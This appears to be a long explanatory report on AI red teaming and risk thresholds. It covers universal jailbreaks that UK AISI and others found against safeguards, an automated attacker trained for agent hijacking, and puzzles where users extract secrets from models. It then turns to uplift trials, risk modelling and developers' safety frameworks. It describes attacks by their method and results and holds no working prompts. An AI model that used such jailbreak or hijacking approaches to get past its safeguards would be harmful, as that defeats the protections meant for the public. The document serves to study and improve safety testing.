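OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an exercise in which four private red-teaming organisations looked for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology, using both human experts and automated methods. They got access on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the card on 9 July. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how the filters had classified each attempt.

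All four had worked with OpenAI before. The company values this because the testers already know its safeguards and don't have to start over with each model. OpenAI fixed the system as reports came in and says it had dealt with all of these organisations' findings before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards separately, in several rounds. Each time, it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours, and OpenAI then tried to fix them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Although retesting had shown that particular jailbreaks no longer worked, it hadn't shown that the next expert would need much longer to find another.

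OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak from these searches, an attacker could initially complete 10% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark despite the safeguards, but 0% after repairs. The 0% applies only to that jailbreak, and UK AISI's results are a good reason not to generalize from it to others.

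The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that a few experts outperformed 80 years of computing, because UK AISI and the automated search may have attacked different versions with different information. OpenAI also doesn't report how many human testers took part or how many hours they worked. A month of access could mean two people working part-time or fifty working every day, so readers can't calculate from the card what either method found per hour or per dollar.

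### Why some subjects need specialists

A model that answers a dangerous question may still give no useful help, because the answer may be wrong. For one request,

P(correct help) = P(model complies) × P(answer is correct, given that it complies)

Suppose a jailbreak raises compliance from 5% to 90% but lowers the share of answers that are correct from 80% to 20%. The chance of correct help then rises from 4% to 18%. That is a serious increase, but someone who measured only compliance would report a much larger one. They could also miss a jailbreak that raises compliance slightly and leaves accuracy intact.

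In cybersecurity, a program can often measure the second factor by checking whether a task succeeded. OpenAI did this with its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the benchmark's tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

Biology has no equivalent for most questions. Either someone has to try the procedure in a laboratory, which may be dangerous or illegal, or a specialist has to judge whether it would work. A confident, detailed answer may contain a mistake that ruins the procedure, and a layperson would miss it. OpenAI used scientists to assess how well its o1 models, now obsolete, could develop protocols for biology experiments. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because judging a more sophisticated answer takes more knowledge. Eventually,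 very few people may be able to do it.

An open test on a dangerous subject can teach participants something harmful, and some of the knowledge needed to judge the answers is secret. Anthropic points out that much of the expertise on national-security risks is inside government agencies. A tester without clearance may not recognise that a model has produced something secret.

This supports using experts as judges more than as attackers. Non-specialists could attack the safeguards with harmless substitute questions, and specialists with the right clearance could then assess real answers in a closed setting. But specialists may ask better follow-up questions when attacking, and they know which parts of a task are hard enough for help to matter.

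### What a small team misses

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that expert testing takes a lot of time and money, which keeps teams small. Size isn't the only problem, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Suppose a share b of flaws lie outside anything the team would think to try, and each of k experts independently has a chance q of finding any other flaw. The team misses a flaw with probability

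b + (1 − b)(1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 20% and q is 30%. Five experts would then miss about 33% of flaws, and twenty with the same background would still miss just over 20%. To get below 20%, the developer would have to add someone who thinks differently, such as a nurse, a teenager or a fraudster. An open crowd may include such people, so it can be useful even if most of its members are less skilled than the experts.

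Language is one likely blind spot. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that most of its red teaming took place in English and usually from an American perspective, though it had joined a project in Singapore that tested in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Working with the same testers for a long time could create another blind spot, since they may keep using methods that have worked against that company's safeguards before. Experts may also have their own interests. Ahmad and colleagues note that early access to a model can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business.

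Time limits make these problems worse. SecureBio's four days with Astra were unusually short, but even five weeks is little compared with the life of a product. Testing late in development also limits how a developer can respond to the results. In the last week, the developer can usually add a filter but can't easily retrain the model or redesign the product.

Experts also work inside organisations that may not welcome what they find. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people involved in red teaming in China. Testing often started only when a product was finished and close to release. One interviewee worked at a social media company whose AI system wrote comments under users' posts. His four-person team divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those, so it was unlikely to find harms that weren't on the list.

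Another interviewee described a test that produced fake news of weather disasters. Managers first thought the material might attract people to the product, but later they angrily ordered the testers to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defenders. He worked for a contractor rather than the developer, but that did not protect him from this pressure.

In several organisations, the testers who attacked the system also had to propose fixes. This can speed up the work, but it may discourage them from looking for problems that would be hard to fix. Interviewees also gave vague and inconsistent answers about whom they were trying to protect.

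The study can't show how common these problems are. More than half of the people interviewed had under a year's experience, five were university researchers, and recruitment was partly through personal contacts in one country. But any company with a launch date has similar incentives. Testers are in a better position if they can report findings to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, or if their contract doesn't let the product team end the test.

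### Attacks by hand and by program

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison of manual and automated attacks on the same targets. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a free online platform where users try to solve puzzles by making a language model reveal a secret or break a rule. The data cover 30 Crucible puzzles, 1,674 users and 214,271 attempts between February 2024 and March 2025, so the models are now old.

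Users chose their own methods, and the researchers inferred afterwards who had used a program from the number and timing of requests and from AI models' analysis of the logs. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the 347 user-challenge pairings that involved any automation, and in 47.6% of the roughly 6,300 that were entirely manual. Automation also did better on 25 of the 30 individual challenges, so the gap doesn't arise because users who automated chose easier challenges.

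But the users who wrote programs were probably more skilled and more determined than the rest. A user who failed with three manual prompts counted as a manual failure if they gave up, but as automated if they stayed interested long enough to write or adapt a program. Part of the 22-point gap therefore reflects persistence, and the data can't show how much.

The way the researchers sorted users adds to the problem. They labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Making more attempts is a real advantage of automation, but the comparison doesn't show whether a program's attempts are better than a person's. A fairer test would compare people and programs with the same number of attempts, and then with the same budget.

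Successful manual attacks were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues warn that this comparison is also misleading, because people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes. They recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, which is sensible advice, but they didn't test it. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. The mixed group may have done worse simply because people changed methods when a challenge was hard.

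In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of attacks that adapt to get past a model's defences, described people as consistently better than automated methods at testing frontier models. But by July 2026, OpenAI had trained an AI attacker that beat human results in one setting. *GPT-Red* (2026) reused scenarios from the late-2025 agent-hijacking competition, replacing the attacks people had written with new ones written by the AI attacker. The AI attacker had a higher average success rate than the people and every other automated method in the comparison.

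OpenAI adds in a footnote that this doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than human testers. That caution is justified because the human testers were a self-selected crowd who wrote their attacks for a competition, OpenAI was testing its own tool, and agent hijacking suits automation, since a program can often judge whether an attack succeeded. The result provides little evidence about whether GPT-Red could notice a new kind of harm or judge a biology answer.

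*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares professionals with an AI agent on an organisation's live computer network. The target was not an AI system, but the study is still relevant because much of an AI product is ordinary software. The researchers' agent compared well with the human participants at a fraction of the cost. But the participants had at most ten hours of active work, while a normal penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The organisation's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would usually have blocked. The result is encouraging for automation, but the researchers say the sample was too small for a proper statistical test, so it can't be used to rank the agent against professionals.

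None of these studies gives an expert team, a crowd and an automated tester the same AI system, access and budget. A study that did so should report which flaws each group found, as well as how many. If experts find n₁ flaws, a crowd finds n₂, and m of them are the same, biologists' standard method for estimating an animal population from two samples gives a total of about

n₁ × n₂ / m

If the experts find 20 flaws and the crowd finds 30, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 100, although the two groups together found only 44. The method assumes that one group's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice both groups find the easy flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Even so, a small overlap would be good evidence that the developer needs both groups.

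### AI systems as testers

Anthropic, like OpenAI with DALL-E 3, has experts probe a model by hand first, then uses a language model to generate hundreds or thousands of variations of their inputs. This takes a fraction of the time people would need.

Automated attackers can also produce training data. Anthropic has used one model to generate attacks and then trained another to resist them, repeating the cycle to find new attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red in this way to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to agent hijacking. OpenAI says it will still use human and outside red teams.

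A model trained and tested against the same attacker may learn to resist that attacker without becoming much safer against others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to agent hijacking rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on tests based on GPT-Red, which cuts the failure rate about 18-fold. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach in Astra's training, so the improvement against an unfamiliar attacker could be smaller.

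OpenAI handles this better in its jailbreak tests. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data. In a separate test, attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists all n attempts. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer worked.

The fixed tests still exaggerate progress between models. OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this. A fairer comparison would include new attacks written against Astra with the same effort.

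People still have to choose what an automated tester looks for. Feffer and colleagues argue that an exercise can find only the harms its instructions allow for. For example, an automated tester told to steal account details might never report that the retailer's agent is rude to bereaved customers. People also have to decide what counts as a failure, check doubtful results and judge whether a harmful answer would work.

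Of the 15 testers whom Ren and colleagues formally interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, partly because the tools didn't meet their needs. Those interviews predate GPT-Red, and better tools may have changed some minds since then.

Automation could also erode human skill. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming with content moderation, which companies have also tried to automate, and argues that automation should help testers develop expertise. If programs take over all the routine attacks, beginners may have fewer chances to learn. But automation could spare people from reading thousands of disturbing outputs, and Ahmad and colleagues hope it will free experts for the most valuable work.

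### Matching testers to purposes

The retailer could sensibly run automated attacks on every new version of its agent and bring in Holm's team before launch and after major changes. It could also hold an occasional open test to look for problems that the automated attacks and Holm's team had missed. A biology evaluation would need much more work from specialists and much less from the public.

The table below compares the three kinds of tester for five purposes. "Evidence" means a study or documented exercise supports the entry, although some of these come from developers. "Judgement" means the entry rests mainly on practitioners' experience or on reasoning. For example, Fortune (2024) reported Anthropic's view that crowds offer more breadth than depth, which is a judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison.

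| Purpose | Open crowd | Expert team | Automated tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Good at finding varied attacks and unexpected uses (evidence) | Limited by its members' backgrounds (judgement) | Very many attempts (evidence), but only at the harms in its instructions (judgement) |
| Depth | Often shallow (judgement), though a few persistent people can find universal jailbreaks (evidence) | Strong, as UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 show (evidence) | Strong where a program can check success (evidence), doubtful elsewhere (judgement) |
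| Hazardous subjects | Unsuitable without vetting or harmless substitute questions (judgement) | The best choice, especially for judging answers (judgement) | Useful for attacking safeguards (evidence), but specialists should check the answers (judgement) |
| Repeat testing | Hard to compare, because participants change (judgement) | Slow and expensive (judgement) | The best choice, if some attackers play no part in training (judgement) |
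| Public legitimacy | The best choice, if participants resemble the people affected (judgement) | Some, if the team is independent of the developer (judgement) | Little on its own (judgement) |

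## How can a risk threshold be defined and tested?

Someone has to compare the test results with a limit. In the retailer example, neither the product managers' ceiling on the attack success rate nor the head of fraud's limit on severity showed how much money the retailer could lose. The retailer could instead set a limit of $50,000 a year in fraudulent refunds, but then it would have to estimate how many fraudsters would try, how often they would succeed and how much each would take. Developers of the most capable AI models have the same problem, but the potential harm is much greater.

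### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A limit of $50,000 a year is a risk threshold because it concerns harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two and describes industries that have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

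Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion limit just by watching aircraft. By the calculation used earlier for failed attacks, it would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to be 95% confident that an aircraft met the limit. Engineers instead measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If an aircraft is lost only when two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the probability of losing the aircraft is one in 10 billion per hour.

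This method suits AI poorly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. No such list exists for a general-purpose model. Also, a worn valve fails by accident, whereas an attacker looks for the combination of failures that will do the most damage.

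AI developers have mostly written capability thresholds in words. The table compares the aviation limit with some developers' thresholds for cyber attacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recorded these developers' thresholds in January 2026. Developers revise their threshold policies often.

| Threshold | What it limits | What someone still has to judge |
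|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing, at one per billion flight hours | Whether the engineers' model of the aircraft is right |
| OpenAI, "High" | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
| Google, first uplift level | "Sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much uplift is sufficient, and which harm is severe |
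| Magic, "Critical" | At least a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure | What such attacks cost with and without the model |

Magic's threshold contains a number, but few others do. An early version of OpenAI's framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues couldn't find out why. They criticise developers for leaving the attacker's skill unclear, since a model that can't help a novice break into a hardened network may help an expert do it.

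Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds let a developer express cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid guarding heavily against one while neglecting the other. They also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a product is ready, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make them low.

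They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work out which model abilities could cause more than that, and strengthen safeguards when a model has those abilities. This seems the right compromise for now, because evaluators can test abilities much more reliably than they can estimate harm. Somebody still has to work out, at least once, how those abilities could lead to harm.

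### From a test score to a yearly loss

Suppose a developer will accept at most $50 million a year in added damage from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Every number in this example is invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model affects only the chance that an attack succeeds. The added damage per year is then

N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H × (1 − s)

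The table explains the symbols.

| Step | Invented value | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The model completes 60% of tasks on practice networks | The evaluation itself |
| Real-world capability | Success per attempt rises from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 3% | Uplift studies and incident reports |
| Capable attackers | N = 100 groups | Police and intelligence records |
| Probability of an attack | a = 10 attempts per group per year | Records of past attacks |
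| Harm | H = $5 million per success | Insurance claims |
| Safeguards | They remove s = 90% of the added damage | Safeguard tests and account monitoring |

The result is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5 million × 0.1, or $10 million a year, so the model passes easily. The test score affects this result only as evidence for p₁, and someone has to decide what a score of 60% on a practice network implies about attacks on real companies.

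Now suppose the number of groups could be anywhere from 30 to 300, and the safeguards could let through anything from 3% to 30% of the added damage. If both values are at the bottom of their ranges, the added damage is $0.9 million. If one is at the top of its range and the other stays at its original estimate, the damage is $30 million and the model still passes. If both are at the top, the damage is $90 million and the model fails, even though its test score hasn't changed.

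The chance of exceeding the limit depends on how the two uncertainties are related. If all values are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about 3% when the two are independent and about 13% when they always rise together. They could rise together if, for example, a published jailbreak both defeated the safeguards and attracted more criminals. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues says that most current risk models assume independence, although it is rarely justified. Checking this assumption gets harder as a model includes more uncertain quantities, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

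Even the worst case here may overstate how well safeguards work, given UK AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks. If skilled groups could get past the safeguards every time, the added damage would be $100 million even with only 100 groups.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When data are missing, risk modellers usually ask experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyber attack. Each combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, much like the formula above, except that AI can change all four. The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then asked how each factor would change if AI systems could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two cyber benchmarks.

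For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity specialists took part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their differences and then estimate again. Each specialist also gave a range for every estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and combined each set into a yearly loss, producing a distribution of possible losses.

According to the models, the AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. But the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, which is a problem because thresholds matter most for AI systems that can do the hardest tasks. To cover more cases cheaply, the researchers also used language models as experts. The language models tended to predict less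 added risk than the human experts did, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

In their January paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing which uncertain quantities influence which others. Each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities pointing to it. They sketch a network for phishing (attacks using deceptive emails) that links a model's writing skill and the strength of email filters to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

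A small invented example shows how such a network uses a test result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its model writes phishing emails at an expert's level. After filtering, employees open 12% of expert-level emails and 1% of ordinary ones. The overall chance that an employee opens one of the model's emails is

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 1% = 5.4%

The model then passes a red-team test that an expert-level writer would pass 90% of the time and an ordinary one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model writes at an expert's level becomes

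(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 67%

The chance that an employee opens an email rises to about 8.3%. If the risk threshold were 8%, this one test result would push the model over it.

Readers can easily see from the network which assumption produced the change. If a critic argued that ordinary writers would pass the test more than 30% of the time, anybody could recalculate the result. But each table grows quickly as factors are added, since a quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as defenders improving their filters in response to better emails. Jackson and colleagues built only illustrative networks and found no standard method for turning evaluation results into the probabilities a network needs.

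### Are rough numbers better than words?

Critics object that these calculations lack base rates, meaning records of how often the event has happened before. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but a model of AI-enabled catastrophes can't be checked this way because they haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose. Workshop participants also worried that detailed models would give a false sense of accuracy. For example, a forecast of $10.4 million in yearly damage looks like a measurement even if it depends mainly on one specialist's guess about the number of criminal groups.

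Supporters reply that verbal thresholds rest on the same guesses. A company that decides its model gives no "meaningful uplift" has also made assumptions about attackers, success rates and harm, but nobody outside the company can see them. Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert assumes 30 criminal groups and another assumes 300, they can look for evidence on how many there are instead of arguing about the word "meaningful".

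The reply is a convincing reason to write the numbers down, but a much less convincing reason to base a release decision on them. A range from $0.9 million to $90 million can show which uncertainty to reduce first, but not whether a model is under a $50 million limit. According to the workshop report, two risk models may also give different estimates of total damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, and a developer could reasonably act on that shared result.

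Such models cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, which is a further problem with using them to clear a product for release. Participants therefore suggested treating many of the models' results as lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to stop, but one below it shows very little about whether the total risk is within the limit.

### A trial with 153 novices

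Researchers can study by experiment whether a model's ability carries over to the people who use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Language models already did very well on written biology tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether beginners could use the models' knowledge in a laboratory.

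For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One could search the internet but not use language models, while the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

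The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

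The top of that interval is about 3.5 times the bottom, so one step of the chain remains quite uncertain even after an experiment in which 153 people spent eight weeks in a laboratory. No comparable experiment can measure how many people want to build a biological weapon.

It isn't clear how far the result applies to real attackers. The trial used mid-2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Participants were beginners who often got wrong answers and may not have recognised them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Someone with more training might get much more out of the same model. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and a developer needs such an estimate to set a safety limit.

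The trial also provided a rare check on expert estimates. Before the results came out, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group would finish the core tasks. Both estimates were far too high, and the main result didn't show the large benefit they had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is only one trial, but it suggests that a panel estimating risk should include good forecasters as well as subject specialists.

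### From uplift to epidemics

Greater skill in a laboratory doesn't increase the risk of an attack by the same factor. When the institute asked forecasters about a future repeat of the trial that found a fivefold uplift, they associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They may have reasoned that most people who gain the skill would never misuse it, and that an attacker faces other obstacles.

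*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about overall risk. They estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median specialist in the paper put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

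An increase of 1.2 percentage points a year would mean at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). A regulator could compare that number with a risk threshold once it had chosen one. Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose a threshold: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

Risk limits from other industries can't be copied here. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, those limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. The specialists' baseline of 0.3% is 3,000 times the most lenient of these, for an event that kills a hundred times as many people. The limits also apply to particular activities, such as transporting dangerous substances, while the forecast covers every possible human-caused epidemic in the world. The remaining option is cost-benefit analysis, which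 requires someone to decide how many expected deaths a medical advance is worth, and neither statistics nor a better test can settle that.

### Uplift without crossing the threshold

Developers have to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold before these questions are settled. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

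Both statements can be true, because a model could save an expert team months of work on a known weapon without being able to help it invent a new one. The verdict depends on what counts as novel and how much a model must contribute. A test can show that a model speeds up familiar work, but someone still has to judge whether that ability would extend to a weapon nobody has made, since evaluators can't safely make one to find out.

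The verdict on CB-2 also doesn't mean that the added risk is small. Well-resourced groups are rare, but they are more likely than novices to complete a weapon once they start, and a known weapon can kill a great many people. A risk threshold would count that harm whether or not the weapon was new. To let outsiders assess a verdict like this, a developer would have to publish its assumptions about who the groups are, how much time the model saves them and what they still couldn't do.

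### Added to what?

Most estimates of AI risk measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. This makes sense for cyber attacks and epidemics, which can happen without AI. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Choosing a baseline is harder. A developer could compare its new model with a world without AI, its own previous model, or the best model a competitor offers. The last two baselines change as developers release better models.

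Suppose a rule lets each new model add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a large epidemic, compared with the models already available. If the risk starts at 0.3% and twelve releases in a row each add the full amount, it reaches 1.5%, five times the starting level, even though every release met the limit. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually make an intolerable level of risk seem normal. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if developers include the models they expect from competitors in the comparison, each can justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

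A moving baseline shows how much a single release would change the risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one off the market may prevent little harm, and a developer should know that before it gives up the benefits of releasing it. But this comparison doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

A developer could avoid the problem by reporting both the risk added since a fixed date and the risk added by the latest model, with a separate limit on each. But the fixed baseline will become harder to estimate. The workshop report notes that as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, there will be fewer records of what they can do without it. To compare against people without AI, evaluators may have to run uplift studies, preferably starting before such people become hard to find.

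### Acting before the evidence is complete

Because risk estimates are uncertain, a developer can leave a safety margin by acting before its central estimate reaches the limit. In the ransomware example, the highest plausible loss was nine times the central estimate. To keep the highest plausible loss under $50 million, the developer would have to act once the central estimate reached about $5.6 million. The model with a central estimate of $10 million, which had seemed well below the limit, would then need stronger safeguards.

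Margins are useful for capability thresholds too. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, and attackers may later give it better tools. A developer can allow for both by setting the trigger at an easier task than the one it fears.

Many industries use two limits instead of one, as with the UK nuclear figures of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce it. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This suits uncertain estimates fairly well, because a company between the limits has to keep improving its safeguards even if nobody knows exactly how large the risk is. Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague, so this approach also needs judgement.

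A stricter approach is to act whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer clearly rule this out.

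The biology trial shows that the choice of rule can change a developer's decision. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of novices' success on a typical laboratory task. The trial's estimate is a 1.4-fold increase, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and extends to 2.62. A developer that acts only on proof that a model has crossed the threshold would have no reason to act on this result, but one that acts unless the evidence rules out a doubling would have to act.

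The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. A developer that waits for proof before strengthening its safeguards benefits from weak tests, since a small study will rarely prove anything. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer with weak tests must keep the stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to run better tests. That is a good argument for using the "cannot rule out" rule where the possible harm is catastrophic.

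This rule will also sometimes lead developers to restrict models that were safe, and legitimate researchers will lose access to useful help. As models begin to pass every available test, evaluators may be unable to rule out anything, and the restrictions would then become permanent. To prevent this, a developer should write down in advance what evidence would show that a model has not crossed the threshold, such as a trial large enough to exclude a doubling, and should start collecting it before the model is ready for release.

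## Who sets the thresholds, and who should?

A developer that strengthens its safeguards only when it has proof of danger exposes other people to more risk than one that strengthens them unless it can rule the danger out. Developers now choose between such rules themselves. Each writes its own frontier safety framework, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can later change the threshold.

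Most frameworks go back to the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where companies signed voluntary commitments. Each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies were supposed to seek input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each one sets its own thresholds.

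### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks that twelve companies had published. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the commitment but had not published a framework. The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

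Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The last column of the table shows what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Highest score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
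| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The ranking is less reliable than the percentages make it seem. The scores average graded judgements, so they have the same weakness as averaged severity ratings. The order also depends on how the four parts are weighted. They count equally, but without governance OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also looked at evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

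The findings about thresholds don't depend on how the scores are weighted. None of the twelve developers expresses the risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none documents how it decided what to accept. Almost all score zero on seeking outside guidance about that decision. None sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. All score zero on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference.

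The frameworks do better on procedure. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. So an outsider can often learn who will make the decision, but not how much risk that person may accept.

The ratings assess companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. A company can also break or change its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised in its framework. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks.

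### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) retained the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

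On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unconditional promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. The change was less sudden than it looked, because the previous version, according to Stelling and colleagues, already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

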